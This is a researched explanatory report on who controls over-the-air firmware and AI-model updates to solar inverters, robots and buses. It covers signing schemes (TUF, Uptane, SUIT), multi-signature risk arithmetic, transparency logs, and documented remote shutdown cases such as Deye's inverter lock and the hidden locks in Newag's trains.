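# Who Controls Over-the-Air Updates to AI-Driven Robots and Grid Devices

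## What is an over-the-air update, and who takes part in one?

An over-the-air (OTA) update is a change to a device's software, AI model or settings that arrives over a network, without a cable or a technician's visit. Solar equipment, home batteries, car chargers and mobile robots now receive updates this way, as phones do, usually from the manufacturer and often for years after they are sold. The manufacturer can often use the same connection to switch the device off.

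### The devices, and why they are online

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, while homes, factories and the grid run on alternating current. An inverter converts one into the other. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), puts the world's solar capacity at almost 3 terawatts, which supplies nearly 9% of all electricity and could not function without inverters. Inverters also regulate how much power flows, disconnect when the grid's voltage or frequency goes out of range, and coordinate with the batteries, car chargers and heat pumps around them.

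A grid-connected battery charges when power is plentiful and feeds it back later, so it needs a converter that works in both directions, either its own or one it shares with the solar panels.

SEIA (2026), the US solar industry's trade association, gives efficiency, automated maintenance, health monitoring and security patches as reasons for remote access to inverters. Remote access also lets companies called aggregators make money by pooling many home systems and running them like a single power plant, which requires adjusting each system from a distance.

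An AI-driven mobile robot moves on wheels or legs and chooses at least some of its movements with a trained model, which is a large file of numbers fitted to examples. An older machine would instead follow rules that a programmer wrote. Operators keep AI-driven robots online to send them jobs and maps, to let a person take over when one gets stuck, and to load a better model once the developer has trained one.

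### Four things that travel over one connection

Firmware is the software, stored in a device, that runs its hardware. A model update replaces or retrains the AI model that decides how a robot acts, and can leave the firmware unchanged. Settings are values that the firmware reads. For example, under the European grid standard EN 50549, an inverter must disconnect if the voltage stays above 110% or below 85% of its nominal value, or if the frequency goes outside the range of 47.5 to 51.5 hertz. These thresholds are stored in a "grid profile" that someone with the right access can edit remotely, according to SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for the European solar trade association.

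A remote command is an instruction, such as "stop", that the device carries out at once. It is not an update because it doesn't change the device's software. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a cap on an inverter's output, which looks like a setting but acts like a command.

In practice, one login often gives access to all of this. DNV assumed, as a deliberate worst case, that anyone with remote access to an inverter can start and stop it, change its set points, load new configurations and install software. Many brands restrict access, but no rule required them to, and DNV's engineers commonly found the restrictions missing when they assessed real sites.

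The differences matter most when a government wants to block something. If it forbids a vendor to send new firmware, every inverter in the field keeps running its current firmware, which already responds to a "stop" command. Remote shutdown still works, and the ban also blocks security fixes. If a filter instead discards every start and stop message but lets the inverter download files, the next firmware version can contain an instruction to shut down on a certain date, or when the grid reaches a certain condition, without any command being sent. DNV describes this kind of hidden trigger. SolarPower Europe therefore asks the EU to restrict both "direct controls and delayed control through firmware and software updates" where the party holding them is outside a trusted jurisdiction. Cutting the internet connection stops remote commands, but a technician can still bring new firmware on a USB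 stick.

### One update, from developer to restart

Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2021) wrote *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The document describes the usual update sequence and names the roles, but it is informational and not binding, and products vary.

Say an inverter has a fault that makes it disconnect too early. A developer, the "author" in the document's terms, corrects the code and packs it into one file, the firmware image. A second, much smaller file, the manifest, specifies which devices the image suits, where to fetch it, and whether to wait before installing it. The author signs the manifest so that devices can recognize it as genuine. Both files go to a firmware server, typically in a cloud data centre.

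A program called a status tracker records which version each device runs. It notifies the inverter that a new version exists, or the inverter checks for one at intervals. In a house, this traffic passes through the home router or a SIM card, and the inverter often serves as the gateway for the battery connected to it. At a large solar plant, the traffic passes through the operator's own control system. The inverter downloads and checks the manifest, then downloads, checks and stores the image.

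The device behaves as before until it restarts. A small program called the bootloader then runs first, verifies the new image again and starts it. If the image is invalid, the bootloader must fall back on another valid version or obtain one. Finally, the device reports the version it is running. Moran and colleagues allow for a person to confirm the installation where safety requires it, as it would for a robot carrying a load up a ramp.

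They also recommend a division of labour in which the author cannot upload firmware and start an update alone, but hands the image to a device operator, who runs the fleet day to day and decides when to deploy. In home solar that division mostly disappears, because the manufacturer writes the firmware, runs the cloud service and sets everyone else's level of access. Moran and colleagues describe an update as "essentially authorized remote code execution", and in home solar the company that writes the code also authorizes it.

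### Who can start, delay, refuse or inspect it

The table shows the usual position for a home or small commercial system. Contracts and brands differ.

| Actor | Start an update | Delay or refuse it | Inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component maker | Writes new code for its part, but normally needs the vendor to release it | Can stop supplying fixes | Its own code |
| Vendor that makes its own devices | Yes, for the whole fleet | Yes | Its own code, and whatever suppliers disclose |
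| White-label brand | Only if the original manufacturer has given it that right | Only with the same right | Mostly by testing from outside |
| Cloud host | Not without the vendor's credentials | Can take the server offline | Stored files, unless the vendor encrypts them |
| Installer | At its own customers' sites, if the vendor's portal allows | By not applying it | Version numbers and settings |
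| Owner | At most by agreeing in an app | By disconnecting the device | Hardly at all |
| Grid operator | No | No direct means | No |
| Regulator | No | Can set conditions for sale or forbid a release | Can demand documents |

A white-label brand sells a device under its own name that another company designed and built. Moran and colleagues use the term "trust provisioning authority" for the party that decides whose signatures the device will accept. This is typically the original manufacturer or designer, though complex supply chains may need another arrangement. The buyer therefore cannot tell from the nameplate who controls updates. A brand can have its logo on the casing, its name on the app and a contract with the customer, and still be unable to issue a fix or hold back a bad one.

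Firmware inspection is weak almost everywhere. A single device may contain several microcontrollers, each running firmware from a different author. DNV points out that security testers have little chance of finding hidden code unless they happen to trigger it. Reviewing all the source code would be more effective, but the vendor would have to hand over its intellectual property, and a third party would have to repeat the review for every release.

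A cloud host can withhold a signed image, but it cannot alter one unnoticed if devices check signatures properly. Commands are less well protected, since a valid login to the management portal may be enough to send them. Langerová, interviewed for PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*, sees the cloud infrastructure behind inverters as the main source of risk.

Owners can in principle disconnect their devices from the internet, but few do. DNV estimates that more than 90% of home and small commercial systems are online, although it used a cautious 70% in its calculations. One reason owners stay connected is that some manufacturers limit the warranty on a device that is offline. Unplugging the router may not be enough, because industrial devices commonly have an extra cellular link for support, which the documentation does not always mention. DNV's testers have found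 no direct evidence of an intentional back door in a solar inverter.

Devices often miss updates through neglect rather than deliberate refusal. DNV found that makers of low-cost equipment seldom issue updates, and that installers feel pressure to apply them only with the more expensive brands.

At plants above about one megawatt, the manufacturer normally loses direct access once the plant is running, and the operator's control system screens incoming and outgoing traffic. The manufacturer still writes the firmware, but the operator can hold a release back. Grid operators can usually send commands to these large plants too, which lets them control output but not firmware. A recent German law extends that kind of remote control down to installations of 100 kilowatts. Moran and colleagues describe critical infrastructure equipment that enforces the operator's veto itself, by rejecting any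 firmware that lacks the signatures of both its author and the operator. Requiring both signatures would be a large change for rooftop systems, which held 65% of Europe's roughly 337 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024.

### Legal authority and technical ability

Legal authority over updates means the right or duty to make or prevent them under a contract, licence or statute. Technical ability means holding the keys and passwords. The owner of an inverter usually cannot change its firmware despite having full legal title to it, whereas a thief with an installer's password can.

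Regulators have legal authority over these devices but cannot directly control their updates. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorize such equipment before anyone can import or sell it, and in July 2026 it generally stopped authorizing new models of foreign-produced inverters and advanced robotic devices, as TaiyangNews' *US FCC Tightens Rules On Foreign Power Inverters* reported. Manufacturers can apply for an exception, but according to SunSpec Alliance's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* (2026), they must disclose where the firmware comes from and who is responsible for software updates. The FCC therefore learns who claims to control the updates.

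In an article in pv Europe, Scherleitner, who works for an inverter maker that competes with the Chinese ones, argues that the manufacturer keeps master access wherever the servers are. This is plainly right technically, since an engineer can log in to a server in Frankfurt from anywhere. Local courts can seize a local server, which is useful, but only after someone has noticed a problem.

De Boer of SolarEdge, an Israeli competitor, adds in the same article that a Chinese company would break the law by refusing its government's request to shut down European inverters, whereas de Boer could refuse such a request. SolarPower Europe points to Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations to support intelligence work, though it considers a conflict between Europe and China very unlikely. Both executives have an obvious commercial interest. Christoph Podewils, who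 heads the lobby group of European solar manufacturers, says in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch". If so, European and Israeli vendors have the same technical ability as Chinese ones, and the case for treating them differently rests on the laws they operate under and on how far one trusts those laws to stay the same.

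### How much of the equipment is Chinese

Wood Mackenzie, a market research firm, counted 589 gigawatts of solar inverter shipments worldwide in 2024. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, supplied 55% of that. PV Tech's *APAC led 589GW global PV inverters shipments in 2024* lists 176 gigawatts for Huawei and 148 for Sungrow. Nine of the ten largest vendors have their headquarters in China. The IEA puts China's share of world manufacturing capacity for solar and battery inverters at around 80% in 2025. These global figures somewhat overstate other countries' dependence on Chinese inverters, because China itself took 330 gigawatts of the 2024 shipments, more than half.

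The Chinese share of inverters in Europe is lower but still high. About 350 gigawatts of inverters were shipped there between 2015 and 2023, according to DNV's analysis of Wood Mackenzie data. Huawei shipped 114 gigawatts and Sungrow 54, and smaller Chinese brands bring the Chinese total to about 226, or 64%. Podewils's lobby group says that 80% of Europe's new solar systems rely on Chinese inverters, which is hard to reconcile with the shipments. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *PV Chart of the Week*, reports a forecast that European-headquartered makers will ship nearly 32 gigawatts within Europe in 2026, almost 6 more than the year before, which implies about 26 in 2025. The IEA puts all shipments in Europe in 2025 at around 90 gigawatts, which leaves at most 71% for all non-European vendors, including Israeli and American ones. The Chinese share therefore seems to be nearer two-thirds, unless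 the lobby group is counting installations instead of gigawatts.

Customs statistics show where devices come from, but for updates, the company that runs the service matters more. According to the research group Loom, cited by DW, 61% of the inverters and 88% of the lithium-ion batteries that Europe imported in 2024 came from China. But a Chinese vendor can build elsewhere. In the United States, Chinese-headquartered companies held nearly half the inverter market in 2024 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, and over the past decade most of their products arrived from factories in Southeast Asia.

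Some of the large fleets come from manufacturers outside China. DNV estimates that seven manufacturers could each manipulate more than 10 gigawatts in Europe if each can reach 70% of what it has shipped there, but the shipment figures in the same study yield six: Huawei, Sungrow and GoodWe from China, SMA from Germany, SolarEdge from Israel and Fronius from Austria.

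## How does a device decide which update to accept?

A device accepts an update if it is made for that device's model, is newer than the last one and is signed with a key the device already trusts. These checks don't cover what the new code will do. They are quite good at blocking updates from outsiders, but they place almost no limits on what the company that holds the key can install.

### The checks, one at a time

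A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in SHA-256's case. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. The manifest contains the hash of the firmware image, which the device compares with the hash it computes from the image it downloaded. This check detects a damaged download or an image swapped by a cloud host, but not a swap of both the image and the manifest.

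A digital signature on the manifest closes that gap. The manifest's author signs it with a secret key, the only key that can produce the signature, and gives out a matching public key that anyone can use to verify it. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2022) points out that one signature is enough for both the manifest and the image, because the signed manifest contains the image's hash.

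An attacker can still generate a new key pair and sign malware with it, and the signature will be valid for the attacker's key. The manufacturer therefore stores the right public key in the device at the factory, and the device rejects any signature that this key does not verify. Whoever chose the stored key largely controls updates, since an owner who cannot replace it can install only software the vendor has signed.

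The device also compares the vendor and model identifiers in the manifest with its own, which prevents it from installing genuine firmware for the wrong product. Moran and colleagues describe two vendors whose products happen to share a name. If each vendor has its own key, the devices reject each other's firmware. If both products accept firmware from the same author, as white-label inverters from one factory might, only the identifiers prevent one from installing the other's firmware.

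Secure boot repeats the verification every time the device starts. Without it, someone could overwrite the stored image after the device had approved it. Typically, a small program fixed in the chip verifies the bootloader, which then verifies the firmware. Manufacturers generally leave at least a minimal part of the bootloader unchanged for the life of the device, because a failed bootloader update could stop the device from starting, as Moran and colleagues noted in their 2021 architecture. Secure boot prevents altered firmware from running after a restart, but it does not stop an intruder who hijacks a running program or sends remote commands with a stolen password.

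Devices need a separate defence against old firmware because its signature stays valid. Suppose version 7 of an inverter's firmware lets anyone log in, and version 8 fixes this. An attacker could send version 7 to the inverter, and its signature would still pass the check. Manifests therefore carry a sequence number, and the device rejects any manifest whose number is lower than the one it has stored. This number belongs to the manifest, not the firmware. Moran and colleagues explain that the vendor can therefore go back to version 7 by signing a new manifest for it with a higher number. This is useful if version 8 turns out to be broken, but it also means rollback protection does not stop whoever holds the signing key from reinstalling old firmware.

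Sequence numbers also fail to protect an inverter that has spent two years in a warehouse. If it still runs version 5 and has no record of version 8, it will accept version 7 as an upgrade. An expiry date in the manifest prevents this if the device has a clock that an attacker cannot set back. However, the date might one day make a device reject the last firmware its vendor ever made. Moran and colleagues recommend leaving it out of the final release when a company stops issuing updates.

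### Several keys with different jobs

If a fleet relies on a single signing key, anyone who steals it can update every device. Keeping the key in a tamper-resistant hardware module gives limited protection if an internet-connected server requests signatures from the module, because an intruder on that server can request them too.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for limiting the damage. Work on it began in 2009, after two researchers had found security flaws in all the popular package managers for Linux, the programs that install and update its software. It divides signing among four roles:

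- The root role lists the keys that devices should trust for each role, and how many of them must sign.
- The targets role signs the hashes and sizes of the files that devices may install. It can delegate part of this job, for example by letting a component maker sign for its own component only.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all the targets files. This prevents an attacker from combining files that the vendor never released together.
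- The timestamp role signs a short statement, renewed often, that identifies the latest snapshot.

An inverter using TUF would fetch the timestamp file first. If nothing had changed, it could stop there. Otherwise it would fetch the snapshot file, the targets file and finally the image, verifying each one before using it.

The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it automatically, but a thief can do little with it alone. The root keys should be kept offline, for instance on a device in a safe. If a thief steals fewer root keys than the required number, the remaining holders can replace the stolen keys. If the thief steals enough, the specification advises assuming that the thief has already installed malware, and it calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

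All the signed files expire, according to The Update Framework's (TUF) *Roles and metadata*. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the network could keep sending last month's files, and the inverter could not detect that it was missing a security fix. Expiry dates let it detect the problem, but it still cannot get the fix while the attacker blocks the connection. Google's Fuchsia operating system uses a modified version of TUF, according to Fuchsia's *Software Update System*.

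### Uptane: one store of images, one director

Cars contain many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), from different suppliers. Carmakers want to choose software for each vehicle on demand, which requires a key on an online server. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems could either allow this customization or withstand a break-in, but not both.

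Uptane, the automotive version of TUF, avoids choosing between offline and online keys by using two repositories. People control the Image repository, which holds all approved software, and sign its contents with offline keys. The Director repository is an automated service that holds online keys and a database of every vehicle.

Say a supplier has finished new software for a brake controller. The supplier signs it, and the carmaker adds it to the Image repository. When a car next connects, it sends the Director a signed list of its installed software. The Director works out what the car needs and signs an instruction containing the image's hash and the serial number of the controller that should install it. The car compares the instruction with the signed information from the Image repository and installs the software only if the two match.

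An intruder who takes over the Director can therefore only choose among images that people have already approved, and cannot send malware. Release counters and hardware identifiers, which the standard recommends but does not require, also rule out old versions and software for other hardware. An intruder who controls only the Image repository cannot tell any car to install anything. The design is not claimed to withstand an intruder who controls both.

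Simple ECUs may be too slow to check everything, so the standard lets them verify only the Director's signature. According to Uptane's deployment advice, an attacker who stole the Director's key and had access to the car's internal network could make such an ECU install malicious software, and the ECU has no truly secure way to stop trusting a stolen key. The advice also recommends against using GPS as a secure clock, because attackers can fake civilian GPS signals.

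Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system that many large carmakers use, has integrated Uptane, according to NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Uptane Releases V.1.1.0 of its Standard; Introduces Deployment Best Practices* (2021). The standard also mentions possible use in connected devices outside cars. For inverters, one organization could approve firmware while another decided which inverters received it and when. But in cars the carmaker sets up both repositories, so the split protects the carmaker from intruders without giving the driver any say over updates.

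### SUIT: a manifest that can require several approvals

The IETF's working group on Software Updates for the Internet of Things (SUIT) is standardizing the manifest. *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a kind of short script, with commands such as "fetch this file", "compare its hash" and "run it". The format was still a draft in June 2026. A device must verify the manifest's signature before it interprets any of the script, so that a stranger cannot attack the interpreter with a malformed file.

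A SUIT manifest can carry several signatures, made by different parties or with different algorithms. Support for different algorithms matters for equipment that stays in use for decades, because a vendor could add a signature designed to resist quantum computers while older devices continued to check the original one. An inverter sold today could switch to the new signature only if its bootloader could be updated to verify it.

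The draft recommends three ways of managing permissions. In the simplest, one trusted key authorizes everything. In the second, the device uses a list of which signer may change which component. The most detailed also limits the commands each signer may use. The IETF's 2022 requirements give code and configuration as an example of components that different parties might need to approve. For an inverter, the vendor could sign the firmware and another party could sign the grid profile. That would stop an installer from changing the voltage limits without permission, but malicious firmware could still ignore the profile.

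Moran and colleagues take a stricter view of unapproved changes than the solar industry does. They class it as a security threat if anyone other than the owner, or an operator the owner has hired, can change a device's behaviour without approval. That includes the manufacturer, which might, for example, remove a feature on which a customer has built a safety system. By this definition, the way many home inverters receive updates is a threat. Moran and colleagues also apply the argument to network operators, because new firmware on many devices can disrupt the network those devices share. They propose two signatures, as for critical infrastructure equipment, with the second reserved for whoever has the right to qualify firmware for a particular network.

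These requirements apply to the manifest format, not to the devices that use it. The format must be able to carry a second signature, but a vendor can comply fully with SUIT using only its own key.

### How much do extra keyholders help?

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of compromising any given signing key, independently of the others. If only one key exists, the attacker has a 5% chance each year of being able to sign an update. If three people each hold a key and the device requires two signatures, the chance falls to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%. If it requires all three, the chance is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

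Extra signatures can also block good updates. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, a 3-of-3 rule blocks about 14% of updates (1 − 0.95³) until all three are available. When an update fixes a hole that attackers are already using, that delay could do more harm than a stolen key. A 2-of-3 rule blocks only 0.73%, which makes it the better compromise if the holders are independent.

The key holders often won't be independent. If two of the three work for the same company, and breaking into that company yields both keys, requiring two keys to approve an update is no safer than requiring one.

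| Rule | Failure per year, independent holders | Two holders under one company | All three under one company | Good updates blocked, independent holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One designated key | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 5% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 0.25% | 5% | 14% |

Even a small risk shared by all three holders can cause most of the failures. Suppose each holder's total risk is still 5%, but one percentage point of it comes from an event that hits all three at once, such as a secret order from a government with power over all of them. The 3-of-3 rule then fails in about 1% of years, 80 times as often as before. Spreading keys among subsidiaries or departments does not protect against such an order. Only holders outside that government's reach would help, and choosing them raises its own problems of cost and trust. TUF's designers saw a smaller version of this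 problem by 2010, when a note, Nmap's *tuf server spec*, advised that no single point of failure should give access to the keys of both the targets role and the release role.

The yearly figures also assume that the holders notice every theft and replace the keys before the next year. On that assumption, the 2-of-3 rule has about a 14% chance of failing at least once in 20 years. If nobody ever notices a theft or replaces a key, each key has a 64% chance of being stolen by the end of that period, and an attacker has a 71% chance of holding at least two of the three, which is worse than the 64% risk of relying on one key. The Update Framework's *Security* accordingly lists both fast key replacement and multiple signatures among its basic principles.

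### Public logs and reproducible builds

Even three careful keyholders will sign malware if someone inserts it into the file before they receive it. Moran and colleagues describe malware on a developer's computer that inserts code into every program a manifest refers to. Uptane explicitly leaves this threat out of scope, along with malware inside a trusted package. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Scudo* (2022) combines Uptane with in-toto, a system in which the participants in a software build sign a record of each step. These records make it harder to tamper with the build unnoticed, but a participant can still do something harmful and sign the record of that step.

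Reproducible builds let outsiders check whether an update was compiled from the source code they reviewed. Two people who compile the same source code usually get slightly different files, because the tools insert things like the time and the name of the folder. If the developers remove these differences, the same code and tools always produce an identical file and hash. A laboratory can then compile the code it has reviewed and compare the hash with the one in the signed manifest. A mismatch could expose a compromised build server, or a vendor that shows reviewers one program and ships another. The laboratory needs access to the source code, and the vendor has to organize its whole build process to be reproducible. British evaluators had trouble matching the software in Huawei's telecom equipment to its source code.

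AI models are harder to verify by reproduction than ordinary software, because a model update contains numbers produced by training, and repeating a large training run is expensive and often gives slightly different numbers. Even a perfect match would establish only where the model came from and would be little help in predicting how a robot will behave with it.

A public log, also called a transparency log, guards against secret releases. The vendor enters the hash of every update in a list that anyone can read and nobody can change without detection. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole list. Changing an old entry changes that final hash. In a log of a million entries, proving that an update is included takes only about 20 hashes, so even a small device could require this proof before installing anything.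 Web browsers already use similar logs for the certificates that identify websites.

Logging would make it difficult for a vendor to send special firmware to one country's inverters and the ordinary version to everyone else. Independent observers would have to compare copies of the log, since its operator could otherwise show different lists to different people. If devices install an update an hour after it appears in the log, the log mainly provides evidence for a later investigation. A compulsory waiting period would give observers time to review the update and object, but it would delay urgent security fixes by the same amount.

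### When the vendor is the threat

A valid signature proves only that someone with the key released an update, so a signed update can still be unsafe. The Update Framework acknowledges that trusting a download means assuming its provider is not malicious. That assumption is reasonable for most software, because the user chose the provider. It is less reasonable when the provider can update several gigawatts of inverters and a government may be able to give that provider orders.

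If the vendor itself releases inverter firmware with a hidden shutdown date, like the triggers DNV describes, the inverter will accept it. The hash matches, the stored public key verifies the signature, the model identifiers are right, and the sequence number is higher than the last. Secure boot then verifies the firmware at every start, which also blocks attempts to remove the hidden instruction. A second signer could have refused the update, but only if it could find the instruction first. If a grid operator discovers the problem after installation, it cannot load a corrected version without the vendor's signature. It can disconnect the inverter from the internet, but the inverter will still shut down on the set date.

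## Have vendors or intruders shut devices down remotely?

Vendors have shut devices down remotely. In November 2024, inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in several countries because of a lock in software that Deye controlled. Outsiders have mostly just demonstrated access. They found ways into about 100,000 inverters and nearly 7,000 home robots, then told the manufacturers. No public case shows a government ordering a vendor to disable civilian devices abroad.

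The evidence varies a great deal in quality, from months of software analysis to the word of one unnamed businessman.

| Case | Main evidence | Devices | Did any stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deye inverters, 2024 | Owners' reports and a partial admission | "A few", according to Deye | Yes |
| Deye microinverters in Germany | Owners' complaints after an update | No public count | Yes |
| Newag trains, Poland | Independent analysis of the software | 24 trains with hidden functions | Yes, but apparently not on a remote command |
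| Farm machines from Melitopol, 2022 | One unnamed witness | Up to 27 | Reportedly |
| Yutong buses, 2025 | The operator's own test | One tested, about 850 in Norway | No |
| AP Systems microinverters, 2025–26 | Researchers' test, then a fix by the vendor | About 100,000 | No known case outside the test |
| DJI home robots, 2026 | One owner's accidental access, which DJI confirmed | Nearly 7,000 | No known case |
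| Unitree robots, 2025 | Published security research | No public count | No known case |
| Undocumented radios in Chinese inverters and batteries, 2025 | Two anonymous sources | Not public | No known case |

### Deye's regional lock

Deye sells inverters under its own name and also builds them for Sol-Ark, a brand sold in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on a German IT blog, traces the deactivations to Sol-Ark's exclusive right to sell in the United States, which it has held since 2018. Several other companies sold Deye-branded inverters there anyway, and Sol-Ark went to court.

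On 15 November 2024, Deye-branded inverters began to shut down. According to the message on the screen, the device was not permitted in Pakistan, the United States or Britain, and owners should contact a particular company in each country. Owners also reported shutdowns in Canada, Puerto Rico, Panama and Costa Rica. One blog reader with a house in Costa Rica described 16 days there without power or water before Deye supplied an unlocking code.

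Deye gave a much milder account to the German news site heise online, reported in *Photovoltaics*. It said that "a few inverters", all in the United States, had displayed a pop-up, and that it had not controlled any of them remotely. The inverters regularly check whether they are authorized and automatically display the warning if the check fails. Deye gave safety as the reason, since these models lack the UL certification that the US market requires.

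Sol-Ark denied any part in the shutdown. It said it had no control over Deye's actions and could not service Deye-branded inverters, although the message suggested that it would. It also offered the affected owners discounted replacements until the end of the year, so it stood to gain some sales whoever was responsible. Two competitors, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek (2024), noted that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which sounds more like a sales dispute than a safety measure. Missing US certification also does not explain why an inverter stopped in Costa Rica.

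It is unclear whether Deye sent a live command or the lock was already in the firmware. The unlocking code suggests a lock stored in the inverter. But the shutdowns began around the same date in several countries, so something probably changed in mid-November. A date written into the firmware could explain the timing, but it would also have stopped offline inverters. BornCity inferred from Sol-Ark's statement that those kept working. The owner in Costa Rica also found different firmware on the inverter afterwards.

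A built-in check that consults a list on Deye's server would fit most of these reports. Deye could then disable an inverter by editing the list and truthfully deny having sent it a command. Only the firmware and the server logs could show whether the lock worked this way. Either way, Deye wrote the check and chose what it tested for. If the lock did rely on such a list, a filter that blocked "stop" commands would not have helped the owners.

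BornCity later added a correction that there was no sign that Deye could shut down inverters sold under the Sol-Ark brand, which run on Sol-Ark's own platform. If that is right, Sol-Ark is a white-label brand that itself controls the connection to its devices.

### The locks in Newag's trains

The evidence is much better for the locks in trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag, although they worked mainly through conditions already in the software. In spring 2022, the independent workshop Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS) finished overhauling the first of eleven Newag trains for Lower Silesian Railways. The train's computer showed no faults, but the train would not move. The same thing happened to other trains, and the railway had to cut its timetable.

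SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They analysed the software of 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023). *Hacking a train* (Titterington, 2024) reports hidden locks in 24 of 30 trains.

Some trains locked after spending at least ten days at the coordinates of particular repair workshops, and others locked when someone replaced a component. One train, scheduled for service in November 2021, was programmed to report a false compressor fault from the 21st of that month. That train was out of use until the following January, so the fault first appeared a year late. Another train contained a modem that received the lock's status from the on-board computer, but neither account describes anyone using it to lock a train.

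Newag denies all the allegations. In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), the company argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It blames unauthorized tampering for any anomalies. But Newag did have money at stake, because SPS had won this contract, worth about $5.5 million, by underbidding it by about $750,000.

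A bigger problem for the tampering theory is that someone other than the researchers would have had to plant the locks, in the trains of several operators around Poland. According to Newag's own chronology, the railway asked it for help starting a train in April 2022, and by BadCyber's account SPS turned to the researchers only after several trains had failed. Newag has since sued SPS and the researchers for almost 6 million złoty (about €1.4 million), but Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, quotes a passage from the lawsuit in which Newag concedes that the researchers installed no modified software. Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, found the researchers' conclusions credible.

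The researchers needed months to find the hidden conditions, even though they had locked trains to study and a workshop was paying penalties for every day of delay. This supports DNV's doubts about security testing.

### The tractors from Melitopol

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They shipped machines about 700 miles to Chechnya, where they reportedly found that someone had locked them remotely. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, by CNN's Fylyppov and Lister, based the story on the account of a Ukrainian businessman in the area. DW noted that CNN did not name its source.

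Accounts differ on how much of the equipment was disabled and who disabled it. CNN reported that the thieves could not use any of it, whereas Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, reports that only some of it was disabled. The trade magazine Farm Equipment names the dealer, Agrotek, as the party that disabled the machines, not Deere itself. The dealer presumably used a system that Deere had provided, but that is different from a US manufacturer intervening in a war.

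A similar claim from the other side has even less evidence behind it. In 2024 Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, accused Elon Musk of remotely disabling a Tesla Cybertruck that Kadyrov said had been used in combat in Ukraine with a machine gun mounted on it. Tesla had not commented when Bloomberg's *Chechen Leader Kadyrov Says Musk Remotely Disabled Cybertruck* (2024) was published.

### What remote shutdown is for

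Few people would object to a dealer remotely locking stolen tractors to make theft less profitable, as long as someone checks who the rightful owner is and can release a machine locked by mistake.

Safety is another good reason to shut devices down. Deye had left a safety relay out of some of its microinverters, small inverters for one or a few solar panels, often on a balcony. The relay disconnects the inverter from the grid when something is wrong, so that it does not energize wires that people may be repairing. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, thought the devices should come off the grid for the time being. Deye told its customers to disconnect them and promised a free external relay.

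Some owners who never installed the relay blocked the addresses of Deye's update servers in their routers, so that the inverter would keep its old firmware and go on working. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that new firmware arrived anyway, apparently from other addresses, and that inverters without the relay stopped supplying power. Deye was enforcing a real safety rule, but it also overrode owners who had done the main thing they could to refuse an update, short of disconnecting the inverter from the internet.

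Deye also cited safety in the United States, but that explanation is far more convincing in the German case. In Germany, a regulator had already taken a position, a specific part was missing, and owners could get their power back by installing it, in some cases the next day. In the American case, the message referred owners to a company that was fighting unauthorized sales of the same inverters.

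Grid operators need remote shutdown for emergencies. On a sunny day with little demand, solar plants can produce more than the grid can absorb, and the operator has to reduce their output quickly. The German law that extends remote control to plants as small as 100 kilowatts serves this purpose. A remote command works better here than new firmware because the operator can stop an inverter and start it again a few minutes later.

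A remote stop lets an operator halt a whole fleet of robots if a new model makes them behave dangerously. But cutting the power is not always safe, because a two-legged robot falls over without its motors and a wheeled one might block a fire exit. The stop command needs to bring the robot to a safe position first, and that depends on software from the same vendor.

### Yutong's buses in a Norwegian mountain

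In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested what a bus manufacturer could do remotely. It took two electric buses inside a mountain, away from outside signals. It used a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old bus from VDL in the Netherlands. The VDL bus could not receive OTA updates.

A Romanian SIM card gave remote access to the Yutong bus's control system for the battery and power supply. The operator Ruter's report, *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, concludes that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable, but does not report a successful attempt to stop it this way. Ruter also found that the cameras were not connected to the internet, and ScandAsia reports that Ruter saw no evidence of misuse. Norway has around 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz.

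Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company states that the communication unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking, and that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. This does not fully address Ruter's concern about the battery and power supply. A manufacturer that can cut the power can take a bus out of service without access to the brakes. Ruter and Yutong also disagree about which systems updates can reach, which an independent examination of the wiring and update software could resolve.

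Ruter can isolate the bus fairly easily because it has only one connection to the outside. Ruter is also adding a system that delays incoming signals so that staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It expects these measures to become harder as manufacturers integrate driver assistance more deeply into their buses.

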